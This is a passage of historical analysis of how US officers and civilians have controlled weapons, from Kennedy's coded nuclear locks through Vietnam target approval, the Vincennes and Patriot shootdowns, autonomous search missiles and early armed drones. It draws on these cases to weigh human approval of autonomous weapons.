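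Representative Chet Holifield, who had led the tour, discussed these worries with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). Holifield thought that American control was only a token and that allied officers might seize the weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt". During the tour, Harold Agnew, a scientist advising the committee, had suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) also gives worry about allies as the original reason for the locks, ahead of worry about terrorists or rogue American troops.

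The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains President Kennedy's order and a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on how the weapons' locks would work. Aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles would have an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from operating until it received a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to detonate. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, troops would keep the plugs in self-destructing safes.

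Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

1. Stop a deranged individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

He thought the available locks would probably stop an individual and would deter troops from using a weapon without authorization. The locks could not fully protect a stolen weapon, because thieves with enough time might bypass them, and engineers had not yet developed a way to make the weapon destroy itself first.

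On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options, which put locks on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. Wiesner estimated that installation would take until August 1964. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million.

When Lemnitzer met the committee that September, he accepted that the locks were useful where foreigners might get at the weapons, but he objected to rushing them onto weapons that only Americans held. He warned that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops might be left with weapons they could not use, and the country could be "disarmed in effect".

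Holifield agreed with the general. He said the committee had wanted protection against sabotage and seizure, and that locks on American ships might cause needless delay. On the 1960 tour, his group had found one base relying on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The legislators who had first proposed the lock therefore opposed the president's broader version of it.

Wiesner had assured Kennedy that the locks were too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He and Lemnitzer could both be right, because the chance that a locked weapon works when ordered is

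A = r × c

where r is the chance that the weapon itself works and c is the chance that the code reaches it in time. Wiesner's assurance was about r, and Lemnitzer's objection was mostly about c. With invented numbers, a weapon that works 95 percent of the time stays at 95 percent if the code always arrives. If the code gets through only 60 percent of the time, A falls to 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 percent, though nothing is wrong with the weapon.

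The president could raise c by moving the code closer to the weapon. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, down to the American custodian in the field, and that giving it to the custodian would make the weapon as ready as an unlocked one. But the custodian could then arm the weapon without asking anyone, and the lock would restrain only other people. Advance authority to fire raises the same difficulty, because a commander cannot use it without the codes. According to Feaver and Geers, NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, held such authority during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, four months after Kennedy's order.

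Lemnitzer's objections are better evidence of what officers wanted than a public speech would be. He spoke in secret, against part of an order his president had already signed, and he was about to succeed Norstad and take command of many of the weapons involved. He accepted a lock that kept other people away from the weapons but worried about one that could stop his own troops from firing.

The Joint Chiefs also objected to a broader limit on commanders. In 1961, as part of a shift toward conventional defense, Kennedy's advisers proposed that local commanders in Europe should not use nuclear weapons, even in self-defense, without explicit authority from the president or someone to whom he had delegated it. The Chiefs answered that NATO's existing strategy was flexible enough.

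### Choosing targets in Washington

The fight over bombing North Vietnam was about who chose the targets, not how the weapons worked. Pilots flew ordinary aircraft and dropped the bombs themselves, but officials in Washington decided what they could hit.

President Johnson authorized Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign against North Vietnam, in February 1965. The Joint Chiefs soon recommended 94 fixed targets, such as bridges and storage areas. Johnson's administration did not approve the list and limited the first strikes to a small area in the south of the country. The Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967) describes the system that followed. Pilots could not attack a target on the Chiefs' list until the defense secretary and other senior civilians approved it. Approval for one attack did not always cover a second, so the North Vietnamese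 could repair a target while American officers waited for permission to hit it again. Pilots also needed express permission from Washington to attack some areas, including a strip along the Chinese border.

In 1966 the Chiefs' list held 242 targets, and American aircraft struck 22 of them. Most flights that year attacked roads, railways and other supply routes well south of Hanoi, the capital, and Haiphong, the main port. Johnson boasted of his tight control over the campaign, saying "They can't even bomb an outhouse without my approval," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stennis Slams McNamara* (2012). As late as August 24, 1967, officials at a White House meeting discussed whether to attack a single airfield, according to Rolling Thunder Remembered's *The Stennis Hearings Witness for the Defense*.

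The administration was cautious because officials who favored a gradual campaign feared that heavier bombing would bring a confrontation with the Soviet Union or China. A pilot who hit the wrong target near the Chinese border might cause far more trouble for the president than for the pilot's commander. The restrictions also did harm, mostly to the aircrews. By the time the administration approved many of the important targets, North Vietnam had built up its air defenses. Those defenses had shot down more than 660 American planes by August 1967, and the subcommittee thought the delay had almost certainly added to the losses.

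### The Stennis hearings

Senator John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat and a hawk on the war, chaired the subcommittee. It began hearings on August 9, 1967, and heard from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and ten senior officers, one of them retired. The day before the first hearing, Johnson authorized attacks on a new group of targets. Rolling Thunder Remembered's *The Air War a Political Brouhaha* says the New York Times reported at the time that he was evidently responding to pressure from Congress.

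By August 25 the administration had authorized strikes on 302 of the 359 targets the Joint Chiefs had recommended. McNamara said nobody had shown that the other 57 were important enough "to warrant risking the loss of American lives". The generals and admirals wanted to hit those too, and had wanted to hit many of the approved targets much sooner.

Their biggest disagreement was over Haiphong. McNamara testified that perhaps 4,700 of the 5,800 tons North Vietnam imported each day came through the port, but that the country could bring in what it needed overland from China. He argued that closing the port would not stop the war in the South. Every military witness called closing it the most important single step the United States could take in North Vietnam. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had seen studies that supported McNamara's view of the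 roads and railways, but he told the senators, "I frankly do not believe it."

The subcommittee backed the officers in its report of August 31. It wrote that civilian authority had "consistently overruled" their unanimous advice, and that the war was going badly enough that the government should now take it. It wanted the port closed, every militarily significant target hit, and officers given more say over tactical details. Like all the witnesses, it rejected indiscriminate bombing of civilians, and it affirmed civilian control of the military.

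The hearings are strong evidence of what officers wanted, because nine serving officers contradicted their own defense secretary before the Senate. They included the Army's chief of staff and the commandant of the Marine Corps, whose troops were fighting on the ground in the South, so support for a bigger air war did not come only from airmen. Their position fits Betts's finding that senior officers were keener than civilians to escalate once a war had begun.

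The hearings are weaker evidence that the officers were right. The subcommittee had no independent test of whether closing Haiphong would work, and a main reason it gave for believing the military witnesses was that they all agreed. It conceded that the Soviet or Chinese reaction was a serious question, but barely explored it. The officers could have been right about the port's military value, and Johnson could still have been right not to risk a war with China over it.

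Stennis, an elected hawk, agreed with the commanders that they should face fewer limits. The restrictions came from Johnson, an elected president who had escalated the war himself and would have been held responsible for any clash with China. Stennis could press for a harder campaign without having to order it. Johnson's position in the chain of command may explain his caution better than any general difference between politicians and officers.

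### Coded locks and human approval

Kennedy's locks look like a precedent for requiring an AI weapon to wait for a person. Both keep a weapon inactive until someone supplies a code or approval that it cannot supply itself. Both also depend on communications, so an enemy could keep a drone from firing by jamming its radio link, much as Lemnitzer feared that the destruction of a headquarters could keep nuclear weapons from being used. Either safeguard can become a formality that restrains very little, for example if the code is kept beside the bomb or if someone approves attacks on any truck in the area an hour in advance.

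The comparison fails because the lock is meant to stop people without authority, such as a mutinous colonel or a thief, while the approval rule is meant to stop a machine from choosing a bad target. People chose where a nuclear bomb went, and once troops had unlocked it, the lock could not prevent an attack on the wrong city. An autonomous drone with a perfect lock could still mistake a school bus for an army truck once someone had switched it on.

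A code held at a distant headquarters in effect also limits the local commander, whereas a rule that officers must approve a drone's targets limits the weapon. Officers' dislike of the locks on American nuclear weapons and the generals' complaints about Vietnam therefore don't show that officers would dislike such a rule.

| Restriction | Who or what it holds back | Who decides | If communications fail |
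|---|---|---|---|
| Target approval in Washington | The commander | President and senior civilians | Pilots keep to targets already approved |
| Coded lock | Anyone without the code | Whoever holds the code | The weapon stays locked, unless the code is already on site |
| Human approval of each engagement | The weapon's software | An operator or commander | The weapon holds fire |

How often approval is needed also matters. A president might release nuclear weapons once in a lifetime and would accept a long delay to avoid doing it by mistake, but a force with thousands of drones might need approvals all day, and a tired operator could start granting them without checking them.

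Predelegation resembles the use of an autonomous weapon more closely than the lock does. Feaver and Geers, who compare it with cyber conflict, describe it as authorizing military action in advance "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". A commander who sends out an autonomous drone with a list of permitted targets does much the same. But Eisenhower authorized a handful of senior officers, had them briefed on what he meant, and could dismiss any who misread it, while a drone's commander cannot brief or dismiss the software.

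## Precision weapons and automatic defenses, 1988 to 2008

In the Vietnam War, American pilots often needed many flights to destroy a target in North Vietnam that President Johnson had approved. By the 1990s a president could choose a single building in another country and expect one missile to hit it, with no pilot at risk. Several senior officers distrusted the limited wars this made possible. Meanwhile the Navy and the Army were using air defenses whose crews had only minutes or seconds to decide whether to fire, and engineers were building missiles that searched for their own targets. Two of the air defense systems killed the wrong people, and the inquiries into those deaths are some of the best evidence of what officers thought about relying on machines.

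### Missiles without pilots

Presidents came to rely on the Tomahawk, a missile that a ship or submarine can fire at a target about 1,000 miles away. The version for attacking land targets measured its own movements over the sea, compared the ground with stored contour maps once it crossed the coast, and matched the scene near the end of its flight against a stored picture of the target. Published accounts credit it with an accuracy of about 12 feet, according to a 2016 history from the U.S. Naval Institute. The missile navigated by itself, but it was not an autonomous weapon because a person had chosen the target.

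Three days before he left office in January 1993, President George H. W. Bush ordered a strike with 45 Tomahawk cruise missiles on a suspected nuclear plant near Baghdad. President Clinton used Tomahawks against Iraq's intelligence headquarters that June, against sites in Sudan and Afghanistan in August 1998, and against Iraq again that December, when American ships launched 325. *Ethics, Technology, and the American Way of War*, a study of four such decisions, argues that these weapons made presidents more likely to use force because they weakened old constraints such as the fear of casualties.

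Precision also made it easier for politicians to supervise a war. If one missile destroys one building, a president can review the target list building by building, which restricts the commander more tightly but places no limit on the weapon itself.

### Powell, Albright and Bosnia

War broke out in Bosnia in the spring of 1992. That October, *Strategy for the Nearsighted*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, complained that by August the New York Times was calling for air strikes against Serbia. General Colin Powell, still chairman of the Joint Chiefs, opposed intervention in an opinion article in the Times.

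Powell (1992) gave his reasons at more length in *U.S. Forces*, an essay in the journal Foreign Affairs. He was skeptical of experts who thought a crisis needed only "a little surgical bombing". When the bombing failed, he wrote, new experts would ask for a little more, and then for troops. His example of a muddled mission was Lebanon in 1983, where the United States put Marines between warring factions and lost 241 Marines and sailors. He accepted small operations that aimed at something short of victory, such as the 1986 air strikes on Libya, as long as the aim was clear and the forces achieved it quickly.

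In this argument, Powell worried that accurate bombs might hit every target and still fail to change the enemy's mind, not that they might hit the wrong people.

In 1993 Powell clashed with Madeleine Albright, then Clinton's ambassador to the United Nations. Powell wrote in his memoirs that she asked him what was the point of "this superb military that you're always talking about" if the country couldn't use it, and that he thought he would have an aneurysm. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reprinted a remark by Kenneth Duberstein, a close political adviser to Powell, who described him as willing to get into foxholes in a crisis, but only with a grand strategy, a moral principle and an exit strategy.

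Albright had reason to be impatient, because international efforts were producing little when Clinton took office. A chapter published by Brookings (2016) describes American engagement as "conspicuously lacking". However, she was an appointee and favored force only under tight limits, so she was not an elected hawk.

Not every general agreed with Powell. In January 1993 General John Shalikashvili, who commanded American forces in Europe, called for air power to enforce a no-fly zone over Bosnia and suggested that a punitive strike might deter Serbia, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). He succeeded Powell as chairman later that year. Powell said little about his views in public once Clinton was in office. When a reporter asked him in April about the chiefs' reported reluctance to endorse limited strikes, he answered that "lots of things are always reported about the views of the Pentagon",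 according to a White House (1993) transcript.

The Clinton administration settled on a compromise, which Stevenson (1996) explained in *The Evolving Clinton Doctrine on the Use of Force*. The administration kept Powell's overwhelming force for vital interests, but would allow limited military means for limited political ends where interests were important but not vital.

### Choosing targets for Kosovo

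NATO tried limited force on a larger scale in 1999. On March 24 it began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Many allied officials expected the campaign to last a few days, but it lasted 78.

NATO had nineteen members, and a government that disliked a target could delay its approval. France objected to several targets in Belgrade, including bridges. The White House reviewed targets where a strike might kill many civilians. The process resembled Johnson's target approvals, except that a commander now had to satisfy several governments.

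The worst quarrel, however, was between two officers. General Wesley Clark, an Army officer and NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wanted the aircraft to attack the Serbian troops who were driving people from Kosovo's villages. Lieutenant General Michael Short of the Air Force, who ran the air campaign, thought chasing scattered tanks wasted bombs. He wanted to hit the leadership, electricity and bridges in and around Belgrade from the first night. In one video conference, Short described a coming strike on a police headquarters in Belgrade as the jewel in the crown. Clark said he put the bombing of troops in Kosovo first, and he invoked rank when Short remarked on their disagreement.

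Short disliked the allies' vetoes much as Admiral Sharp had disliked McNamara's. But Clark, who was also a commander, had to keep nineteen governments in the war, and he passed some of their political limits down to Short as orders.

Neither man's position came mainly from fear of hitting the wrong target. Short at first kept most aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect the crews from Serbian missiles, though at that height it is hard to tell a military truck from a tractor. On April 14 American pilots bombed a convoy near Djakovica that turned out to be carrying refugees, and about 70 people died. Short then let some pilots fly lower to identify targets. By setting the original floor, he had accepted a higher risk to civilians to reduce the risk to his own people.

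Precision did not prevent the war's most notorious mistake either. On May 7 a B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs hit the building they were aimed at, but the Central Intelligence Agency had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency. The officials who reviewed the target used databases that gave the wrong location for the embassy. Human approval adds little safety if everyone who approves a strike relies on the same incorrect information.

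### The case for limited strikes

The columnist William Safire, one of the people Powell had in mind, rejected the general's description of his view in a September 1995 column, *Powell Is Wrong, Wrong, Wrong*. He wrote that he had always wanted "a whole lot of NATO bombing" to protect the Bosnians. NATO was bombing as he wrote, and about three weeks of air strikes that August and September helped bring the Bosnian Serbs to negotiate. The Dayton peace agreement followed in November. In June 1999 the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, withdrew his forces from Kosovo, and NATO had lost no one to enemy fire.

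So Powell was wrong if he meant that limited bombing could not succeed. But Croatian and Bosnian troops were also advancing on the ground in 1995, and in 1999 Milošević had lost Russian support and faced a possible invasion, so the bombing does not fully explain either outcome. The Kosovo campaign also grew as Powell had predicted. When the first few days of bombing failed, NATO sent more aircraft and attacked more kinds of targets, including the power stations Short had wanted to hit from the start. American ships and submarines alone fired 202 Tomahawks.

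### USS Vincennes

In these disputes, people chose the targets that the weapons hit. Air defense is different because a crew may have a few minutes to identify an approaching object and depends on a machine to do it.

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The cruiser carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that can track many aircraft at once. Seven minutes after detecting the airliner, the crew fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

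Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), used the ship's data tapes to work out what had gone wrong. An operator selected the airliner on the screen to read its transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft. He left it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airfield instead of moving with the plane. A military aircraft parked there probably sent the reply that he attributed to the airliner, and he announced that it was an F-14 fighter.

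The petty officer reporting the target's altitude then called out that it was descending toward the ship, faster and faster, and by the end he was yelling. The tapes show that the airliner climbed the whole time and was at about 12,900 feet when the ship fired its missiles. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the spoken reports without looking. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the plane did not descend through that height until 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. A Navy medical team suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit a story they already believe.

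Captain Will Rogers had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He had held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. He had also consulted the admiral commanding the task force, who told him to warn the aircraft first and then agreed to the shot. But the admiral had no usable data link and had to rely on the ship's reports, so his approval was not an independent check on Rogers's decision.

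Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. The Navy had an interest in that conclusion because its leaders had feared for the controversial system's reputation, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported. The first official account had also been badly wrong. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had said that the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor, both of which were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. But the tapes of Aegis's measurements contradicted both the crew and Crowe.

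The machine still contributed to the mistake. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude as it changed, and Crowe recommended adding a simple sign for "ascending" or "descending". It also doesn't follow that Aegis should have fired by itself. Crowe noted that nobody had advertised it as able to identify aircraft types, and an automatic rule might well have treated the plane as hostile because it was not answering and was heading straight for the ship.

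Fogarty recommended no discipline for the officers, and blamed Iran in part for letting an airliner fly over a battle. General George Crist of Central Command gave the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, but Crowe recommended against it and the secretary of defense had it withdrawn. If commanders are careful because they expect punishment for a wrong engagement, as principal-agent theory suggests, this outcome gave them only a weak reason to be careful. An officer who fires in what looks like self-defense may have less to fear from an inquiry than one who waits and loses the ship.

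### The Patriot in Iraq

The Army's Patriot is a ground-based missile battery that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop. Its automatic mode puts the human on the loop, meaning the battery fires unless the operator stops it.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s, has described how soldiers came to trust its automatic mode. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the mode's logic to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects it could mistake for a missile. The Patriot had to work lower down, among ordinary aircraft. Some in the Army favored the automatic mode from the beginning, but the first official guidance told crews not to use it. Then, in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived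 too fast for a person to manage the shot. The Army thought it had worked well, and afterward put less experienced people in the crews and trained them less. Hawley warned in 1992 that this would end badly, but his warning had no effect.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 22. Britain's inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found a long chain of causes:

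- The Tornado's identification transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning.
- The Patriot's computer held very broad criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. A Tornado descending to land met them.
- The battery had no codes for a second, simpler identification system that every coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the air traffic.

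The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The British inquiry listed those rules among the causes.

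Commanders reacted by putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look, but they left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. On April 2 interference between radars produced a false missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers from standby to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no real missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a nearby Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

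An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the shot in flight. Hawley thought that unfair, since the officer had either forgotten or never known that "ready" now meant "fire". In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot's radar after the plane's instruments showed a missile radar tracking it. No soldiers were hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

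The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed to a statistical reason why automatic operation suited this war so badly. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so even rare mistakes made up a large share of the shots. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots faced nine missiles. The Patriots shot down two aircraft, which was about one per 20,500 sorties but two of the eleven targets engaged, or 18 percent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the crews had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent of engagements, and a slower, more careful procedure might have let many missiles through. The board wanted more operator control, but it acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would need the kind of automatic operation the crews had been trained for.

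Army officers reached similar conclusions. A July 2003 Army briefing recommended operating the batteries manually and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In air defense, an autonomous unit usually means one cut off from its headquarters, like the battery that hit the Tornado, so the quoted remark is probably not about machines choosing targets. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defense center, worried about his operators' "absolute trust in automation". Army investigators wrote that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

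The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, went further and barred them from firing, even in self-defense, without its approval for each shot. Hawley thought this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile could land before permission arrived. No more missiles came, so the decision harmed no one. Officers had imposed on other officers the same kind of delay that generals had resented when it came from Washington.

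Hawley doubts that putting a person back in charge solves much, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds. In his experience, the requirement for human control could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console, and an automated weapon is in practice fully automatic if its crew is poorly trained.

### Three missiles that searched for targets

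Patriot crews had a screen to watch, but some missiles fly over the horizon and pick a target there, with nobody to confirm the choice. Armed forces withdrew, cancelled or modified three such weapons for mixed reasons, though people who favor human control sometimes cite them as proof that officers won't accept autonomous weapons.

The first was the anti-ship Tomahawk, which entered service in the early 1980s. A crew fired it toward where they believed an enemy ship was, and there it flew a search pattern and locked on to a ship by itself, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. The Navy withdrew it in 1994 and converted the missiles to attack land targets, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*.

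The U.S. Naval Institute's explanation is that the fleet could not identify and locate ships well enough at several hundred miles, and that the missile was slow. At 500 miles an hour, a Tomahawk takes 36 minutes to cover 300 miles. In that time a ship making 35 miles an hour can move 21 miles in any direction, so the target could be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,300 square miles. The missile might hit a merchant ship, which would be a legal and moral disaster, or find nothing, which would waste an expensive weapon. A history written two decades later can't show which outcome worried the Navy more. The Soviet fleet, the main target, had also stopped being much of a threat by 1994, and presidents wanted land-attack missiles. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Navy later planned to bring back an anti-ship Tomahawk, based on a version that its operators could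 redirect in flight. That suggests the Navy had objected more to poor information about targets than to the idea of an anti-ship Tomahawk.

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was an American project for a small, powered, winged munition. It would fly over an area for about half an hour, scan the ground with a laser, compare the shapes it found with stored models of tanks and missile launchers, and attack a match. The Air Force ended the project in the mid-2000s without putting the weapon into service. Unease about letting it choose targets may have contributed. But the Air Force was also buying another small weapon, the Small Diameter Bomb, which glides to coordinates that a person has chosen, and new munitions often fail to win funding over their competitors. The public record does not establish why the project ended, so LOCAAS is poor evidence for either side.

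Britain's Brimstone missile, conceived during the Cold War to stop columns of Soviet tanks, is better evidence. A pilot could fire several at an area, and each would use its radar to find an armored vehicle. By the time it entered service in 2005, British pilots were flying over Iraq, and they would soon fly over Afghanistan. Their target might be one pickup truck in a village. The rules of engagement required a person to control the attack, which the radar version did not allow. In 2008 the Royal Air Force had a laser seeker added to several hundred missiles so that someone could mark the exact vehicle and keep the beam on it until impact.

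The concern here was clearly about hitting the wrong target. But the change was made to comply with a rule, and officers, lawyers and ministers wrote the coalition's rules together, so it doesn't show what the pilots or their commanders would have chosen. The modified missile also kept its radar, and a crew could still fire it the old way if the rules allowed. That might have been the sensible choice against a tank column in open desert, with no civilians for miles.

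### How much was fear of the wrong target?

Powell, Clark and Short argued about whether a particular kind of bombing would win, and human control of weapons figured very little in their arguments. Short set a minimum altitude that put his pilots' safety ahead of certainty about what they were bombing.

Officers did fear weapons that fired or searched by themselves, but the best-documented case of that fear came late. In the 1990s the Army trusted the Patriot more than its own psychologist thought wise, and its generals turned against automatic operation only after the Patriot had killed allied airmen. This fits poorly with the idea that officers distrust new weapons because they know how equipment fails. Officers had evidence from earlier tests and from near misses in 1991, but the Army mostly ignored it because the weapon seemed successful.

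The reluctance also depended on the setting. Officers wanted a person to check the target when friendly forces or civilians far outnumbered enemies, as over Kuwait and in Afghan villages. None of these cases shows a commander insisting on human approval during a mass missile attack, and the 2012 text of Directive 3000.09, written with the Patriot incidents in mind, made an exception for defenses against such attacks.

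## Armed drones, 2000 to 2016

Crews fly the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, by satellite link, often from another continent. A crew member fires every missile, so both aircraft have a human in the loop. David Deptula, a retired general who once ran the Air Force's surveillance arm, disliked the word "drone" because it suggests the aircraft are autonomous. He told the History News Network, in *What You Don't Hear in the Media*, that there was "nothing autonomous" about how they use weapons. The disputes over drones are therefore only indirect evidence of what officers think about autonomous weapons, but they are better evidence of who welcomes a new weapon and who holds it back.

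### Who takes the shot?

In 2000 American intelligence agencies sometimes knew where Osama bin Laden was, but not reliably enough for a strike. The idea of looking for him with a drone came from the military. According to the 9/11 Commission, the Joint Staff's director of operations, Vice Admiral Scott Fry, had ordered a search for ways for Americans to observe bin Laden themselves. His staff considered putting a powerful telescope on a mountain near a training camp, and also considered using the Predator, then a small unarmed Air Force drone. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, became the most enthusiastic supporter of using the Predator.

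The Predator first flew over Afghanistan on September 7, 2000. Twice that month its camera showed a tall man in a white robe at a compound near Kandahar, and analysts decided he was probably bin Laden. But the drone was unarmed, so any attack would have to come from elsewhere, and Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, would not consider a strike without some assurance that bin Laden would stay in one place.

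An armed Predator would remove that delay. General John Jumper had seen Predators used in the Balkans while he commanded American air forces in Europe. He started the program to arm them and later took direct charge of it. He told the commission he would be shocked if any program since the 1980s had moved faster.

George Tenet, the civilian director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), was the most senior doubter. He wanted to know what the chain of command would be, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA firing missiles outside military command. When two of his senior officials said they would happily pull the trigger, Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority.

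On August 1, 2001, the deputy heads of the national security agencies concluded that the CIA could legally kill bin Laden with a Predator in self-defense. They left their bosses to decide who would authorize a strike, who would fire and who would pay. The Defense Department's representatives took no position on any of this. The CIA and the Pentagon fought over who would pay, since a Predator cost about $3 million, but their leaders were not competing to be the ones to fire it.

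Some of the doubts were about the equipment. Engineers had designed the Hellfire missile to destroy tanks, and the version planned in mid-2001 could not hit a moving vehicle. Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, wanted the armed drone but opposed sending unarmed ones back first, in case the Taliban shot one down and paraded "a charred Predator in front of CNN". Officers on the Joint Staff shared that worry.

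A week before the September 11 attacks, cabinet-level officials agreed that the country needed the armed Predator but that the aircraft was not ready. General Richard Myers, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, stressed its value for surveillance, which might allow broader air strikes on al Qaeda's training camps. He was interested, as Powell would have been, in a bigger attack than one missile aimed at one man.

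The attacks ended most of the argument. In the Hoover Institution podcast *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald say that James Roche, the civilian secretary of the Air Force, removed the remaining bureaucratic obstacles. They describe resistance within the services before the attacks. The commission attributes more of the delay to technical problems and concludes that the debates in Washington had little effect on the pace of work by Jumper's officers and engineers.

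### Gates and the Air Force

By 2008 commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan were asking for more drones than they could get, mainly to watch roads for insurgents planting bombs. Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who served under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama, took their side. In an April speech at the Air Force's university, he said he had been trying for months to get more surveillance aircraft to the wars. He said people were "stuck in old ways of doing business" and it had been "like pulling teeth", HeraldNet's *Defense secretary scolds Air Force* reported. The number of aircraft had doubled in recent months, but Gates said that was still not enough. He set up a task force modeled on the one he had used to hurry armored vehicles to the troops, according to DVIDS.

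The Air Force played down the criticism. Dyess Air Force Base's *Secretary Gates praises Air Force for support of war on terrorism* emphasized the praise in the speech and presented the complaint as frustration with all the services. Gates himself said something similar three days later, telling reporters that he meant the bureaucracy of all three services, not military leaders in the combat zone, according to FlightGlobal.

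That answered only the insult and left the complaint unaddressed. The Air Force had a better defense, which was that it didn't have enough trained people. Deptula said it took about 200 people to fly one continuous patrol and study its video. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was a one-star at the time, told the Hoover Institution podcast that the service eventually kept about 65 patrols in the air at once. At Deptula's rate, that would take about 13,000 people, and no service can train that many in a few months.

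Shanahan also admitted to a less practical reason. The Air Force would accept the surveillance mission, he said, only if it did not "come at the expense of the rest of the manned community", meaning the pilots of fighters such as the F-15 and F-16. He recalled daily pressure from Gates, who had no patience with anyone unwilling to send more to the wars.

In June 2008 Gates removed the Air Force's chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, and its civilian secretary. According to the podcast, Gates dismissed Moseley for his resistance over drones. Gates himself cited the service's careless handling of nuclear weapons. The two men had also fought over how many F-22 fighters to buy, so drones were at most one cause among several. Moseley's successor, General Norton Schwartz, had flown for special operations and came to regard drones as the most important advance since radar.

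The officers running the wars wanted the drones, and Gates, a political appointee, pressed their case against the Air Force, which had to provide them. The dispute therefore did not set cautious commanders against a hawkish politician. Gates had little sympathy for officers preoccupied with the next war, but Moseley was a service chief, not an operational commander, and had to prepare the Air Force for future wars as well as the present ones.

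### The people who call in air strikes

Generals in the field mostly wanted drones for surveillance. To learn how troops felt about relying on drones in a firefight, Schneider and Macdonald surveyed joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft attacking near friendly troops, and joint fires observers, who help find targets but are not certified to control those attacks. They described combat situations and asked whether respondents would prefer a crewed or uncrewed aircraft.

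Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, report reaching about 450 people from all the services between 2014 and early 2015. Early participants helped recruit later ones (a snowball sample), so the percentages may not hold for controllers in general.

When the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high, almost 90 percent of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider explain this by distinguishing confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one for it. Respondents wanted pilots with "skin in the game", and some imagined drone crews as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional tie to the troops on the ground.

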